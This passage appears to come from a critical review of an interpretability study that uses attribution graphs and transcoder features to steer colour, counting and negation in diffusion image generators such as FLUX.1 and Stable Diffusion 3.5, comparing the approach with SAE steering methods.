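In every generator, suppressing the target feature alone fixed the colour in only about a fifth of the cases. Suppressing the right text features as well made a large difference, which supports the source of the redness traced in the graph. The number of suppressed features does not by itself explain this difference, because suppressing three companion features chosen by contrast mostly destroyed the object.

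But co-activation can find useful companions without a graph. It requires only a record of which features are active on each prompt, which an SAE can supply as well as a transcoder. The margin over co-activation is therefore the best measure of what tracing adds. That margin is small and uncertain in FLUX.1[schnell], but much larger in the other two generators, at 19 points for the requested colour in FLUX.1[dev] and 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with less destruction in both.

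These repeats are the strongest evidence in the paper that tracing selects better features than counting co-occurrences. They still depend on one automatic rater and on the five or six prompts whose normal pictures were red. On FLUX.1[schnell], the rater agreed with the annotator on 88 percent of the pictures and found a smaller difference in destruction than the annotator did, so it does not seem biased towards the graph. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even the graph's companions destroyed a third of the objects, which is too many for a practical editing method.

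### What a comparison with established SAE steering would add

All the features in this comparison came from the same transcoders, so the experiment tests ways of choosing features within one dictionary. The team did not compare its method with an established SAE steering method. Three of the selection rules rely only on when features are active, which may not be the best way to choose features for steering.

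In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished language model features that detect a pattern in the input from those that change the output in an understandable way, and found that few features do both well. To identify the second kind, they strengthened a feature once on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words that the feature's direction favours. Discarding features that scored low on this measure raised the result on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of a Gemma model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in a later layer.

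A similar rule for images could be to strengthen each candidate briefly and measure how much redder the picture becomes. This would need no graph and would be a stronger baseline than co-activation. If it worked as well as the graph, the 40 minutes of computation per graph would be hard to justify for steering, although the graph might still be useful as an explanation.

A fair comparison would also have to vary the strength. The team used −80 throughout the colour test, although the position test showed that a strength can easily be too low or too high. Companions chosen by contrast destroyed most objects at −80 but might work well at −10. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case in a benchmark of 1,000, where a single SAE feature had to make a change such as altering the colour or material of one object. Some of their prompts state a conflicting attribute. They measured the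 change inside the target region separately from the damage outside it.

They also compared SAE features with a demanding reference, a direction computed from the difference between two runs of the generator, one with the original prompt and one with a prompt for the desired picture. With their better selection method, a single SAE feature achieved on average 69 to 82 percent of this direction's gain, depending on the generator. They picked the best strength for each case using the same score they report, which inflates the absolute gains. Even so, single features can evidently steer diffusion transformers well when chosen for the edit. The low success of the target feature alone in FLUX.1 may therefore be partly due to the choice of that feature and strength rather than a general limit of steering one feature at a time.

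### Where the interventions failed

Graphs gave much less control over colour leakage, in which the colour of one object spreads to another. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blueness feature contained a few weak contributions from text features for red. If these contributions cause leakage, strengthening them should turn the cup red. On a grid of 16 similar prompts, multiplying the contributions by 30 turned the blue object red in 25 percent of pictures, but in 62.5 percent the surroundings turned red instead. The team found that the relevant features appear in the graph for only some seeds, so an intervention based on one seed's graph can fail on another.

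The results for counting were weaker than the graph had suggested. On a prompt for five apples, the graph showed text features for every number from two to eight, which made a blurred representation of "five" a possible cause of the errors. To test this, the team multiplied the features for one number at a time by 30 and counted the objects in pictures that should have contained five.

| Strengthened number | Average count |
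|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numbers produced more objects, but strengthening "five" made the count worse. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model represents the order of numbers robustly but not their exact values. The multiplier of 30 may also have been too large, and a smaller one might have brought the count closer to five. Either way, the graph did not provide a method for correcting the count.

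The model almost always failed to follow negation. Given prompts such as "a room without a cat", it left out the cat in only 7 of 80 pictures (8.75 percent). The team had found text features that respond to words such as "empty", "abandoned" and "without", but multiplying them by 30 raised the count only to 10 (12.5 percent). Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

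The team proposes that the text tokens represent the negation correctly but the information never reaches the image. The experiment doesn't establish that the tokens represent the negation correctly. A feature that responds to both "empty" and "without" may represent emptiness in general without specifying that the cat should be missing, in which case the problem would already exist in the text tokens. Information about "cat" evidently did reach the image, since changing the word's text features was enough to remove the animal.

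Prompts for a bicycle with square wheels were equally hard to correct. A text feature for roundness was much weaker when the prompt said "square", yet the wheels stayed round. Multiplying it by −80 to suppress it had no effect, which is hard to interpret because multiplication can do little to a feature that is barely active. Strengthening text features for angular shapes didn't help either. Only the corresponding image features had a visible effect when multiplied by 80, and they produced square outlines around round wheels.
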